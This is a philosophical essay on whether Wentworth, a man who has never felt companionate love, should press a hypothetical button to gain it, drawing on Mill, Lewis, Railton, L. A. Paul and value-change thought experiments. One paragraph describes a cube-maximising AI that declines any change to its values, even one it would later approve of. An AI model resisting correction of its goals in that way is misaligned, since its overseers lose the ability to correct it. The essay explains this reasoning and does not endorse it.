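Researchers distinguish a temporary loss of social pleasure from a lasting trait. *The Predictive Value of the NEO-FFI Items* describes the temporary kind as accompanying conditions such as major depression and drug withdrawal. *Social Anhedonia and Solitude* contrasts lasting social anhedonia with the passing withdrawal of people who are depressed. Wentworth doesn't advise people with ordinary oxytocin signalling to switch it off, because he thinks they would just end up depressed. He says that never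 having had the feeling "is importantly different".

He is right that it's different, mainly because a person can keep their values after losing the feeling. The father still cares about his children and still thinks that a good father loves them. He wishes he could feel that love again because of values he already has, so a treatment that worked would bring his feelings back into line with them. The button would give Wentworth something that he has no reason to want, given his present values.

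The father has also built his life around people he loves. He may have turned down a job abroad to stay near his mother, and moved to a house with a bad commute because it had a garden for the children. Without the affection, he still lives with those choices but lacks the feeling that led him to make them. Someone who has never felt companionate love has probably made other choices, and may not have this problem. The father also remembers what the feeling was like, so he can miss it.

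Depression takes away much besides love, such as sleep, appetite and interest in work, so a wish to recover from it isn't a wish for love alone. A clearer example is a woman whose depression has lifted on antidepressants, who sleeps well and enjoys her job, but who notices that her husband's jokes no longer warm her. If she wants that warmth back, she wants something close to companionate love in particular. She might still decide to go without it for another year because she fears the depression more. That would be a considered choice to give up some love for the sake of something else, though she would make it hoping to get the feeling back.

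A parent who hasn't bonded with a newborn falls somewhere between people who have lost the feeling of love and people who have never had it. She has never loved this child, so she isn't asking to get an old feeling back. But she has loved other people, expected to love her baby, and believes the baby deserves it. Her case shows that a person can want to love somebody before feeling any love for them. Someone with no capacity for love might want the same thing for their child's sake, depending on how much they already cared about the child in other ways.

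One reader who urged Wentworth to reconsider said that losing companionate love would be like losing joy, and that people would urge someone born without pleasure to fix it. The reader is surely a good judge of what losing that love would mean to him, but he already values and relies on it, so his judgment doesn't tell us what someone who has never felt it would want.

The difference also limits what we can infer from contentment. A person who has never felt love may not miss it simply because they have never thought about it, just as people before recorded music didn't miss having a record collection. That doesn't mean they would turn love down if offered it. Wentworth's case is more interesting because he has considered the offer and declined it.

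### How much one refusal can show

The claim that every reflective agent would want to feel companionate love is false if even one agent understands the feeling, reasons well about it and still rejects it. This is true no matter how many other people want the feeling.

Wentworth meets some of those conditions. He gives reasons, has replied to objections and doesn't seem to be speaking on impulse. But he has never had the feeling, and his main reason for not wanting it is a prediction that it would make him less ambitious, which he admits is more speculative than his point about relationships. One commenter agreed that it probably has that effect, but knew many relationship-minded people who were still intensely committed to ambitious work, with partners who shared or supported their ambitions. If Wentworth's prediction about himself is wrong, his refusal may rest on a factual mistake, and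 he might change his mind once he learned the truth. A firmer counterexample would be someone who said they wouldn't want the feeling even if they could have it without losing anything else they cared about.

Someone who believes in convergence could reply that even this person hasn't reflected enough. That may be true, but to show it they would have to identify a fact the person doesn't know or a faulty step in the person's reasoning. If their only evidence is the person's refusal, their claim is true by definition, like the claim that all normal people need to belong.

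Wentworth's refusal doesn't refute the more modest claim that most people who lack companionate love would choose it after careful thought. To test that claim, researchers would have to find people who have felt little or no such love for as long as they can remember, describe what would change, and ask whether they would want it. They would have to ask again some months later, because the first answer may be only a first reaction. If nine in ten said yes both times, Wentworth would be wrong about what typically happens, but the remaining answers would still need an explanation.

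## Whether someone who has never felt love can judge it

A researcher who offered the button to people without companionate love would be asking them about a feeling they had never had. Several of Wentworth's readers made this objection to his refusal. They said he can't know that he doesn't want the feeling, because he doesn't know what he is missing.

This objection supports the second premise of the argument for convergence, that a person who knew what love was like would want to feel it. But it is easier to show that Wentworth can't judge love than to show that he would favour it if he could judge it.

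### Joy, a pill and a late discovery

One commenter asked Wentworth to imagine someone who has never felt joy. Such a person might turn joy down for reasons like Wentworth's, and the commenter thinks that would be a mistake. The person's "value function", the rule by which they rank outcomes, already included a variable for joy that "was just always set to zero". A drug that gave them joy would change the variable's value but not the rule.

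Suppose he ranks lives by the sum *aA + jJ*, where *A* is how much he achieves, *J* is how much joy he feels, and *a* and *j* are the weights he gives them. If *J* has been zero all his life, *jJ* is zero whatever *j* is, so we can't tell from his past choices how large *j* is, or whether it is zero. He might value joy without knowing it, as the commenter says, but he might just as well not value it. The drug might also change *j* as well as *J*, which is what Wentworth fears about love.

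The commenter adds that the desire for good experiences is more fundamental than the desire for any particular one, and that Wentworth probably has it already. He may well, but people differ in how much they would give up for good experiences. Another reader claimed he would switch off all his conscious experience for twenty years if that made him 5% more productive and had no other downside. He also doubted that emotions, like eyesight, could be added to a mind without changing the rest of it. If emotions are part of how a mind is built, Wentworth may have no variable set to zero.

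A different commenter imagined a magic pill. Someone promises that it will improve your life and that other people were happy they took it, but won't say what it does. You could rationally refuse out of fear or uncertainty, but not on the grounds that the pill goes against your values, because you don't know what it does. On this view, Wentworth may decline to press the button, but he shouldn't compare it to heroin, since that assumes love is a shallow pleasure and not something more like the satisfaction of an achievement.

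This is the most careful of the arguments because it only requires Wentworth to withdraw a claim. But he knows more about love than anyone could know about the pill. He has spent his life among people who feel it, and has seen what they put up with and what they give up. A man who has never been drunk can know that he doesn't want to drive home the way his brother does after a party, even if he can't say how pleasant the party was for his brother. Wentworth grants that love must feel very good, since it seems to make up for so much, but he can't tell from outside whether it is good in a way he would respect.

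The last example is a man who has his first orgasm at forty. The commenter who raised it asked whether his values have changed or he has found out that they had gone unmet for forty years. Most people would probably say they had gone unmet, because they picture a man who has wanted sex since he was fifteen, and his long frustration is the evidence that he already valued it. A boy who thinks kissing is disgusting at nine may feel differently at fourteen, but it would be odd to say that he had an unmet value at nine, because he only gained that value at puberty.

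Whether Wentworth is more like the man or the boy depends on whether he shows signs of frustration. One reader predicted that if he examined his other values, he would find "an aching hole at the edges" where love would normally connect to them. Another suggested that his research might be a substitute for love. Either, if true, would be evidence of a hidden value. So far he has said that other people's relationships puzzle him, which isn't the same as longing for one.

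### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill thought that experienced people could settle disputes of this kind. In *Utilitarianism*, first published in 1861, he argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. He held that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both, and can appreciate both, clearly prefer it, leaving aside any feeling that they are morally obliged to. If they wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, it is also higher in quality. Mill says that if a satisfied fool sees no reason to envy Socrates, it is because the fool knows only his own side of the question, while Socrates knows both.

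Wentworth's readers treat him as the fool in Mill's comparison. One suspected that perhaps nobody on Earth would give up the ability to feel companionate love just to avoid the bad relationships he complains of. Even if that's true, people who would keep the ability pass Mill's test only if they also know what it is like to live without it, and most of them have loved somebody since they were small. They may have been lonely, but a lonely person can still feel love and just has nobody to share it with.

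So each side is judging the change by its current values. A woman who loves her husband sees losing the feeling as a loss because she values the feeling, while Wentworth sees gaining it as neglecting his work because he values his work. Either of them might be content after the change, when they would be judging by different values.

Mill's clause about moral obligation is harder to apply here than it was for him. If someone asks a mother whether she would give up her love for her son, she may say no because the idea feels like a betrayal. Her answer expresses loyalty, and she may not have compared life with that love to life without it.

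Some people come closer to knowing life both with love and without much of it. One is the woman whose antidepressants dulled her affection for her husband. If the affection returned, she could compare the two states, but she would have spent the flat months with values, habits and a marriage formed while she loved him. Someone who had lacked the capacity for love from birth and gained it as an adult would be a better judge, and we would need many such people to apply Mill's test properly.

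The test works better on the narrower question of how far companionate love would take Wentworth over. One commenter has felt both infatuation and companionate love, found infatuation stronger and more distorting, and concluded that a person who can handle infatuation can handle companionate love. Wentworth has had crushes and evidently handled them. This is only one person's report, but it comes from someone who has felt both, and it is some reason to think that Wentworth overestimates the effect companionate love would have on him.

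### What a better-informed self would want

Other philosophers have looked for the answer in how the person would react under better conditions. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, holds that something is a value if and only if we would be inclined to value it under ideal conditions.

Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains how Lewis defined the terms. To value something is to desire to desire it. The ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person has imagined the thing fully enough to know what it would be like to have it. "We" may be a large group or just the speaker. On this account, love is a value for Wentworth if he would want to want it once he had imagined it fully. His present opinion doesn't settle this, because Lewis ties value to people's attitudes but denies that their opinions about value are automatically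 true. This makes the argument about joy more respectable, since a person could have the disposition for years without anything triggering it.

Wentworth may be unable to imagine companionate love well enough to judge it. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, describes the usual way of finding out what has basic value. You get clear about what a thing is like and see whether it moves you enough to give you at least a "vicarious experience" of valuing it for its own sake. If Wentworth tried this with companionate love and felt nothing, love might not be a value for him, or he might lack the response that the method relies on. He couldn't tell which from the result alone. A good novel or his experience of crushes might help him partly imagine love, but he couldn't be sure how accurately.

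Svavarsdóttir also doubts that being disposed to value something settles whether it is valuable. Someone may care a lot about having spotless surroundings and still doubt that spotlessness is worth much. A person who came to want love under ideal conditions could have the same doubt about love.

In Peter Railton's 1986 account, what is good for a person is what an ideal adviser would want him to want. The adviser is the same person, but with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and he makes no mistakes in reasoning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

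Even on Railton's account, an adviser who likes love won't necessarily recommend it, because he is choosing for someone else's situation. A retired boxer who loved the sport can still advise his nephew not to take it up. Similarly, an informed Wentworth might know what love is like, and even love his friends, but advise the actual Wentworth not to press the button because his life is arranged around other things.

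Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of such theories to two intuitions, that a person's good must be connected to what moves that person and that the motives we would have with full information are better than our current ones. These intuitions agree for Lonnie and for the walker at the rotten footbridge, but they may conflict for Wentworth, because if he can learn what love is like only by becoming someone who loves, learning this will also change what moves him.

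### Whether one adviser can know every life

Richard Brandt thought that a rational desire is one that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information. In 1988, J. David Velleman replied that it is unclear what having the facts vividly in mind means, because people can represent the same facts in different ways, and different representations move them differently. One person could tell Wentworth that if he pressed the button he would be glad every evening when he heard a key in the door, and another could tell him that he would spend a thousand evenings listening to complaints about a colleague he had never met. Both descriptions might be true, and no rule determines which of them a fully informed person would have in mind.

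In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel asked how the adviser could learn what each possible life is like. Reading reports wouldn't be enough, because some things can't be learned from a description. Living every life in turn wouldn't work either, because he would remember the earlier ones, and some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. The life of an Amish farmer who has seen little of the outside world may be an example. The adviser could perhaps forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end. But he would then have to rank lives that had each been judged by different standards by the person living them.

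Sobel also worried that an adviser with such wide experience might see his actual self as we might see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that this self would be better off dead. Some of Wentworth's readers react to him a little like this, though much more kindly, when they compare his condition to a life without pleasure, but their dismay doesn't show that he is badly off.

In 1995 Connie Rosati argued that the adviser's character is a problem as well as the adviser's memory. What a person can experience depends on their traits. A timid woman can't find out what boldness is like for a bold woman unless she stops being timid. No single person can have all the traits needed to appreciate every life, and if an adviser did acquire many new traits, it's unclear why the original person should defer to that adviser. In Wentworth's case, the adviser needs the capacity for love to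 know love from the inside, but has to lack it to know the other life from the inside. Without it he isn't fully informed, but having it makes him one of the lovers.

These objections are strongest against an adviser who is supposed to know every life a person could lead. The button involves only two lives, and one person could live them one after the other and remember both. So ignorance is a smaller obstacle than the possibility that the experience might change the judge, which living the two lives in sequence doesn't remove. Judges may also disagree. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, says that theories of Lewis's kind repeatedly face the problem that people's responses don't converge, and Lewis himself conceded that ideal judges might differ.

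### Becoming a vampire

The philosopher L. A. Paul has a thought experiment about this kind of choice. In *Vampires and life decisions* (Oxford University Press), she imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. The bite is quick, painless and permanent. You would gain new senses, strength and immortality, but you would have to sleep in a coffin and drink the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends have already become vampires. They tell you that life now has a meaning it never had before, that they would never go back, and that they can't explain it to a mere human. In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk on the same case, your family has become vampires too.

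Paul calls such an experience transformative, meaning that you have to go through it to know what it will be like for you, and that it changes your core preferences. She concludes that you can't rationally choose whether to become a vampire based on what it would be like to live as one. If pressing the button is like becoming a vampire, neither Wentworth's refusal nor his readers' confidence can be based on what love would be like for him.

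Friends who have become vampires may praise the life because it is good, or simply because the bite turned them into creatures who like being vampires. Suppose a vampire would praise the life with a probability of 95% if it were good, and with the same probability if it weren't. Then the praise shouldn't change your opinion, even if you hear it from a hundred friends. People who love are in a similar position when they say they would never give love up. A contented person who has never felt love is too, if lacking love tends to make people uninterested in it.

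Testimony is more useful when it concerns something that both parties care about. A vampire who used to be a keen gardener could tell another gardener whether she still gardens. Paul says that deciding to have a first child has the same structure as deciding to become a vampire. One of Wentworth's readers, who has a nine-month-old son, said that the baby required some compromises but that he hadn't come to care any less about his other goals. That is better evidence for Wentworth than a report of how wonderful the baby is, because Wentworth is worried about his own other goals. However, the father presumably could already feel love before his son was born, so he changed less than someone gaining that capacity would.

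The button might also be less drastic than the vampire's bite. A commenter suggested that gaining the feeling as an adult would be more like finding out that your nose had been blocked and that food actually tastes good. Wentworth's character and habits would already be in place, and he would probably handle the new feeling about as sensibly as he handles the others. In that case the experience would be new to him without changing much of what he wants. If Wentworth's fears are right, it would change what he wants as well. Nobody knows how far an adult's preferences would shift, and that may depend on how much of the circuitry for attachment he already has.

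Paul suggests that the most rational way to choose may be to ask whether we want to discover who we'll become. Wentworth has some of that curiosity, since he says the button might be interesting as an experiment. But people differ in how much they want to find out, and someone who likes who he is and has work to finish can reasonably prefer not to.

### The same test applied to heroin

Wentworth's comparison is a useful check on Mill's test, because a good test shouldn't favor heroin. People who have used heroin have known life with and without it. Many keep choosing it, so heroin does rather well if we judge by their choices, but it does badly if we judge by what they say. The commenter who wrote about joy pointed out that many people regret having tried heroin and few think it is simply wonderful.

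Mill knew that people who are capable of higher pleasures sometimes settle for lower ones. He replied that they had usually lost the ability to enjoy the higher ones first. This would disqualify a man who no longer takes any pleasure in food, music or his friends, which seems right. But if Wentworth is correct about ambition, it might also disqualify a man who used to be absorbed in his research and now, happily married, can't see why it mattered so much to him.

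Lewis offers another way to exclude heroin. He describes a thoughtful addict who craves his high but hates the craving. The addict desires the drug but doesn't desire to desire it, so by Lewis's definition he doesn't value it. We could therefore ask judges both whether they have the desire and whether they are glad to have it. Most people are glad to love their families, so love passes this test, while heroin fails it, at least for this addict.

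A hypothetical heroin that did no damage to the body would pass the test if it made everyone who took it sincerely glad to want more. Its users would know life with and without the drug, prefer life with it, and endorse that preference. Someone who hadn't taken it might still be horrified, since the drug produced the approval along with the pleasure. To exclude it, the test would also have to require that the judges' approval not be merely an effect of the thing they are judging. One way to check is to ask whether the experience serves anything they cared about beforehand. Another is to ask whether they still approve after the effect has worn off.

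Love does fairly well on the first check for many people. A man who always wanted to be less selfish may find that loving his daughter made him less selfish. Wentworth says he can't see what love would do for him. He may be right, or he may be failing to imagine it. Passing such checks may or may not be enough to justify a change in one's values.

### What a trial could settle

Wentworth's readers have shown that he can't be confident that the feeling of love itself is contrary to his values, because he may have values that nothing has yet brought out. He can still say that he dislikes what love seems to do to people and would rather not risk it. But for the same reason, his readers can't know that he would embrace love after feeling it, and they know even less about what every other reflective agent would do.

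A reversible trial would give better evidence than either side has now. If the button worked for three months and then stopped, Wentworth would remember both conditions, and the feeling would no longer directly influence his verdict. If he wanted it back, that would be better evidence than the testimony of many happy couples, and if he didn't care, his refusal would be much harder to dismiss. Either way, this would still be one man's verdict, and the next person to try the button might disagree with him.

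He would have to fix the end of the trial in advance, because if he could extend it while feeling love, he would be deciding as a vampire. He would also need to wait after the trial before giving his answer. Losing the feeling might depress him, as he expects it would depress other people, and he might then want love back mainly to stop feeling miserable, much as an addict in withdrawal wants heroin.

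Three months may also be too short. Companionate love grows slowly between particular people, so he might feel only a new warmth towards friends he already had. He could look for a partner during the trial to learn more, but she wouldn't have a button, so she would still love him after the three months ended.

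## Whether to accept a change in one's own values

A trial would show what Wentworth thought of love after feeling it, but he would still have to decide how much that later opinion should count. He argues against pressing the button based on his current values, and by those values, pressing it looks to him like injecting heroin.

### The heroin comparison

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The capacity for love would give him a new value, probably stronger than any other single thing he cares about.
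2. Most people can satisfy that value fairly easily.
3. A strong value that is easy to satisfy draws effort away from values that are harder to satisfy.
4. By his present values, the lost effort is a cost and the new satisfaction counts for nothing.
5. He should therefore leave the button alone, for the same reason that he should leave heroin alone.

Wentworth means "easily" in a relative sense. He knows that many people are lonely, but in *But You’d Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?* he says companionship is still easier to get than a successful medium-sized company or a seat in local government.

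The comparison is about heroin's psychological effects, not needles or overdoses. Heroin gives people something big and new to chase, and they stop caring about what they used to chase. It can also make them feel good in a situation they would once have thought terrible. Wentworth knew men who seemed happy even though they worried about earning enough to support girlfriends with almost no income. He doesn't want to become happy in a relationship like that.

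Wentworth would still choose his own partner if he pressed the button, though. One commenter on *How I Learned That I Don't Feel Love*, the essay in which he first described his condition, advised checking that a person is kind before committing to them. The commenter suspected that infatuation and anxious attachment cause most bad matches. Wentworth gets crushes, so he already runs some of that risk. Companionate love might make it harder for him to leave a bad partner, but he stayed in his last relationship for ten years without it.

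Heroin may not always take people over either. Another commenter remembered learning in a university class that some doctors used heroin often, before it was illegal, and still functioned well. The class also covered the Rat Park experiments, in which rats in rich surroundings were less interested in drugged water than rats in bare cages. These are recollections rather than data, but if the effect of even a strong drug depends on what else is in a person's life, a man with absorbing work may have less to fear from love than the comparison suggests.

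### How strong love is, and how soon it is satisfied

Wentworth attributes the strength of love to oxytocin, but repairing the oxytocin receptor might provide only part of what makes love compelling. In *Love Drugs*, Earp and Savulescu explain that oxytocin and vasopressin seem to help voles remember their partners, while dopamine links those partners with reward. They also quote a leading vole researcher who thinks most published findings from oxytocin nasal sprays are probably not real effects.

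Wentworth could drop oxytocin from the argument and rely on what he has seen people put up with for love. But people who say that love matters most to them are often talking about a mixture of affection, sexual desire, infatuation and the relief of being accepted. One commenter who made this point called the warm feeling on its own mild and pleasant, with no immediate urge for more. Another says he is satisfied after spending a certain share of his time with his girlfriend, and that more time with her is still nice, the way a snack is nice when you're no longer hungry.

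If people can satisfy their need for love as easily as they satisfy hunger, it should interfere with their work about as little as eating does. Wentworth thinks love is different because people who feel a loving connection become content with mediocre achievements. Whether that happens depends on why someone is ambitious. A man who stays late at the office because he dreads his empty flat may well go home earlier once somebody is waiting there. A mathematician who wants a theorem proved still has that reason to work after finding love.

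In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes caring about the world as the mathematician does. He thinks a scientific discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone enjoys it. He wouldn't move into a simulated world even if he could take a pill to forget it was simulated. If Wentworth's ambitions are like this, love would compete with them for his time but wouldn't replace them.

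### Love and ambition

Wentworth's main evidence that love works against ambition is that about half of people choose to have children. He thinks oxytocin is usually the main motive, and that the children then take over their parents' lives for a decade or more. He interprets the midlife crisis as exhausted parents having to relearn how to care about everything else.

A commenter strongly doubted that oxytocin is why people decide to have children, especially for men, and thought it more likely that oxytocin attaches parents to children they already have. A mother who felt no love would still have to get up at night to look after her baby, so the lost decade is better evidence about the effects of having children than about the effects of love. The same commenter said that a happy family is a reasonable ambition for most people, so some of what Wentworth counts as lost ambition may be ambition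 for something he doesn't want.

Several of his readers combine love with ambition, like the young father and the ambitious couples who support each other's work. But people who want or feel love sometimes put work first. One commenter knew people who badly wanted a partner but put little effort into finding one because they didn't want to jeopardise their productivity. Another, who feels companionate love, moved to Canada for a PhD and accepted that their relationships would suffer.

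But even readers who value love tend to agree that it has some downside. The man who compared extra time with his girlfriend to a snack thinks Wentworth would become somewhat less ambitious. Another commenter values caring about people very highly, but still thinks they would probably be a more capable researcher if their interest had shifted from people to things over the past decade. These readers disagree with Wentworth mainly about the size of the effect. The man with the girlfriend gives up about an hour a day for her, roughly 6% of his waking time.

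Neither side has a fair sample. Wentworth notices relationships that look bad from outside and overlooks ordinary ones. His readers comment on essays by a researcher, so someone who gave up research to raise four children is less likely to be among them. Nobody in the discussion cites a study that follows people's ambitions before and after they come to love someone. Even such a study wouldn't be quite the right comparison, because nearly everyone in it would have had the capacity for love all along.

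One commenter suggested swapping the roles of love and ambition in Wentworth's argument. Suppose a woman is content with her family and has never wanted to achieve much. Someone offers her a button that would make her ambitious. She has seen ambition make people miss their children's birthdays and take pride in working weekends, which she would hate. By her present values she should refuse, and she could reasonably call ambition a drug. This doesn't refute Wentworth, but it shows that his argument has little to do with love in particular and gives a reason to be wary of any strong value one doesn't already have.

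### Handling one more emotion

The commenter who called love mild also pointed out that someone who had never felt anger could make the same argument. He would see people shouting at strangers in traffic and be glad to be spared it. But most adults, unlike small children, have learned to be angry without throwing things, so the commenter expected Wentworth to cope with love too. Another commenter thought love would overwrite Wentworth's values about as much as cannabis, sweets and sex do. That could be quite a lot, but a person who keeps their other values in mind can usually stop in time.

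Wentworth has some practice at changing his feelings. He told a reader that when he began to be infatuated with someone, he reminded himself of what he could realistically expect, and the feeling mostly died down. This worked because infatuation had given him false expectations. Companionate love may not involve any false belief to correct. If he loved a friend, he might simply want to spend Saturday helping her move house more than he wanted to work.

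The commenter who invented the exercise pill thinks Wentworth judges love by its worst cases, and that by the same reasoning one could refuse to enjoy exercise. Bad cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. But most people would approve of the exercise pill before taking it because they already want to be healthy. Wentworth would need a similar reason to accept love.

### Judging a change by present values

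The rule behind his refusal is that a person should accept a change in their values only if they expect the result to be better by the values they hold now. If *V* is the way the person currently ranks outcomes, they should accept the change when the expected value of *V* is higher with it than without it.

erratio, a member of the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates the rule with Gandhi as a perfect pacifist. Someone offers him a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him and leave his other values as they are. He refuses, because he doesn't want his future self to do things that he now thinks are wrong. It would make no difference to point out that he wouldn't feel guilty afterwards, since the missing guilt is part of what makes the pill so bad. One of Wentworth's readers compared the button to this pill, with love in place of murder.

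*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI, describes a second pill, which would make you obsessed with producing tiny titanium cubes. After taking it, you would beg not to go back to caring about your own happiness, because then there would be fewer cubes. Your later approval is obviously no reason to take the pill. The essay uses this example to explain why an AI that wanted only cubes would decline to become a creature that pursues happiness. Even if the AI correctly predicted that it would approve of the change afterwards, it would decline because it would expect fewer cubes.

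"Would Any Reflective Agent Want to Feel Companionate Love?" also describes a drug that would make you feel delighted whenever you opened a car door. You open car doors to get into cars, and enjoying it wouldn't make you any better at buying groceries. It might make you worse, if you spent your time opening and closing the door. Most people would decline this drug simply because it is pointless, even though it doesn't attack their values as the murder pill attacks Gandhi's. Wentworth fears that love would take him over as the cubes would, but he could also decline it just because he sees no point in it.

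The rule allows some changes. erratio asks whether it would be right to make Gandhi take the pill if a serial killer were hiding under his bed, or if only Gandhi could stop a researcher who was about to finish a dangerous AI. Gandhi might choose to take the pill to save millions if he cared most about how many people die, but he would refuse even then if he cared most about never killing anyone.

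### The button in numbers

To apply the rule to love, suppose Wentworth's present projects are worth 10 to him (the numbers here are invented). If he pressed the button, love would take up 30% of his effort, and he would lose 3 of that value. Love would also bring him joy worth 8 to someone who values that joy.

| Whose values | Without love | With love | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's now, if such joy is worth nothing to him | 10 | 7 | Refuse |
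| Wentworth's after pressing the button | 10 | 7 + 8 = 15 | Glad he pressed it |
| Wentworth's now, with a probability *p* that they already include such joy | 10 | 7 + 8*p* | Press if *p* is above 3/8 |

If he is sure that love's joy is worth nothing to him, he should refuse, because he now rates the new life at 7 and his current one at 10. If he pressed the button anyway, he would rate the new life at 15 and the old one at 10, and he wouldn't want to go back. Each judgment is correct by the values he holds when he makes it. That later rating of 15 gives him no reason to press the button now, just as the cube-maker's satisfaction gives nobody a reason to make cubes.

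But he may already value such joy without knowing it, as the commenter who wrote about joy suggested. If the probability of that is *p*, life with love is worth 7 + 8*p* to him on average. This is more than 10 when *p* is above 37.5%, so he should press the button if *p* is higher than that and refuse if it is lower.

The result depends heavily on how much value his other projects would lose. If love took 6% of his effort, as it roughly does for the man with the girlfriend, they would lose 0.6, and he should press the button at any probability above 7.5%. One commenter thought he could also leave the question until his field had matured and he could retire. If his remaining projects were then worth only 2, diverting 30% of his effort would again mean a loss of 0.6. Any help that love gave to his other goals would reduce the loss further.

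The size of the hidden value matters too. Suppose he already values such joy, but only at 2 instead of 8. Then life with love is worth 9, and he should refuse it even if he is certain that he values the joy. So his readers have to persuade him that, by his present standards, he would like love enough to make life with it better than life without it.

### Wanting to want love

Wentworth's curiosity about the button may not show that part of him wants to love. Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher who made second-order desires a central topic in 1971, distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to move one to act. *Frankfurt's Theory*, an online summary of his view, describes his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts. She might want to feel the craving for a drug so that she can understand her patients, without wanting the craving to make her take it. She lacks what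 Frankfurt calls a "second-order volition", the stronger wish that a desire should actually move one to act.

Wentworth seems to be in her position. He would find it interesting to know what love is like, but he doesn't want it to direct his life. Love that never moved a person to call a friend or sit by a hospital bed would hardly be love, so he can't have the feeling without some of its influence.

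He also doesn't refuse on principle to change. In *A Self-Dialogue on The Value Proposition of Romantic Relationships*, he writes that if he is ashamed of something about himself, he generally considers it a shortcoming by his own standards and wants to fix it. He describes himself as "reflectively stable" about his values, meaning that when he examines them, he doesn't want different ones. He would presumably want to fix his lack of love if he saw it as a shortcoming.

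But second-order desires are desires too, so the button could also change them. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles turned to how a person's higher-order desires relate to one another, and to an ideal of identifying wholeheartedly with some of them. This helps describe someone who is torn, such as a man who wishes he were more devoted to his family and also wishes he were more devoted to his work, but it doesn't help someone choose between two versions of himself that would each be wholehearted. For example, a person who had taken the cube pill would be wholehearted about cubes.

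### A gap where love belongs

The reader who predicted that Wentworth would find "an aching hole" among his other values also suggested that it might come from values about things that are hard or impossible to have without love. If so, he would have a reason to press the button even if he didn't value love itself. For example, a man who very much wants to be a good father, but can't stay patient enough without feeling affection, has such a reason.

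Some of Wentworth's other feelings may point in this direction. He told readers that he winces when he sees people in pain and tears up when he sees someone crying. Cuddling sometimes makes him want to wrap the other person up and keep them safe so they can relax. That sounds like part of what other people call love. Love might complete it, or it may already be complete, since he can keep someone safe for an evening, be glad he did, and go back to work in the morning without feeling that anything is missing.

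He can look for a gap without pressing any button, for instance by asking if he keeps trying to get something from people and failing. If he found one, the rule itself would favour love. This is the most promising argument for his readers because it doesn't require him to defer to values he doesn't have. But they can't draw a general conclusion from it, because someone else's values might have no such gap.

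### Learning to value something

A test based on present values seems to leave out one ordinary way in which people change. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who try to acquire a value that they don't yet fully grasp. A student takes a course in classical music because she wants to appreciate it, but she can't yet say what is so good about it. She may get through the first symphonies by thinking about her grade, but she knows that the grade isn't a good enough reason and that there is a better one she has yet to grasp. Callard calls such learner's reasons "proleptic" and thinks it can be rational to act on them.

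If she is right, a strict version of the rule is too narrow. The student can't show that a life with music would be better by the values she has at the start, because she doesn't yet know how to rank it. Someone could pursue love in the same way. A woman who had always kept her distance from people might suspect that her friends understood something she didn't, and spend more time with them in the hope of learning it.

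The student already feels that she falls short, and that feeling gives her a reason to continue. Wentworth has looked at what other people get from love and feels no such lack. Callard's account could show that he would be rational to aspire to love if he felt drawn to it, but not that he is irrational if he doesn't.

The student also changes gradually. She can drop the course in any week, and she judges each step by values that have shifted only a little. The button would skip those steps. But small steps have their own danger, as Scott Alexander showed in a 2012 essay with another version of Gandhi's pill. Gandhi is offered a million dollars, which he can give to charity, to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He might accept. But he might then take a second pill more readily than the first, and after enough pills he would be someone the original Gandhi would have done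 anything to avoid becoming. A person who learns to love one friend at a time could likewise reach a life they would have refused at the start. Whether this is growth or corruption depends on whether the final values are good, and we can't judge that from the size of the steps.

### An emotion that nobody has

Perhaps Wentworth just prefers what he is used to. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one study they cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who had reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

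To detect the bias, Bostrom and Ord recommend considering a change in the opposite direction. People who think it would be bad to raise human intelligence should ask whether it would be good to lower it. If they think both would be bad, they should explain why the present level happens to be about right. *Reversal Test*, a short entry on LessWrong, quotes the reasoning that when a quantity could take many values, only a few are likely to be better than the values on either side, so it would be surprising if we already had one of those few.

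The test doesn't fit Wentworth neatly, because if he feels no companionate love, he can't feel less. One commenter asked him a question that serves a similar purpose: would he take a drug that dulled his pleasure in food or his sex drive if it gave him more drive to pursue his ambitions? If he wouldn't, he wants neither more nor fewer easy pleasures than he has, which looks like the electricity customers' preference. He could answer that he already values food and sex but doesn't value love. That is a good answer if present values are the right standard, but whether they are is what is in dispute.

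Most people who feel love wouldn't want to feel less of it, but many might hesitate to feel twice as much. One reader of *A Self-Dialogue on The Value Proposition of Romantic Relationships* has a strong drive to bond with a partner and worries about losing even a highly problematic relationship. This reader finds their relationships meaningful but wouldn't wish a drive that strong on anyone else.

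A better check is to imagine an emotion that no human has. Suppose each member of another species forms a lifelong bond with a particular stone. They carry the stone everywhere, grieve if they lose it, and say that nothing else in their lives is as good. Stones are easy to find, so nearly every member of the species is happy. They pity us and offer us a pill that would let us feel the same attachment.

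I suspect most people would say no, including most of those who want Wentworth to press the button. They would believe that the feeling was wonderful and still not want to spend their evenings with a stone. Anyone who would refuse the stone but thinks Wentworth should accept love needs to name a difference between the two. That difference can't be familiarity, because love is unfamiliar to him. The obvious difference is that a friend, unlike a stone, can love you back and be better off for it. That may well be a reason to prefer love, but it is a claim about what love is worth, and it doesn't follow from the fact that people who feel love are glad they do.

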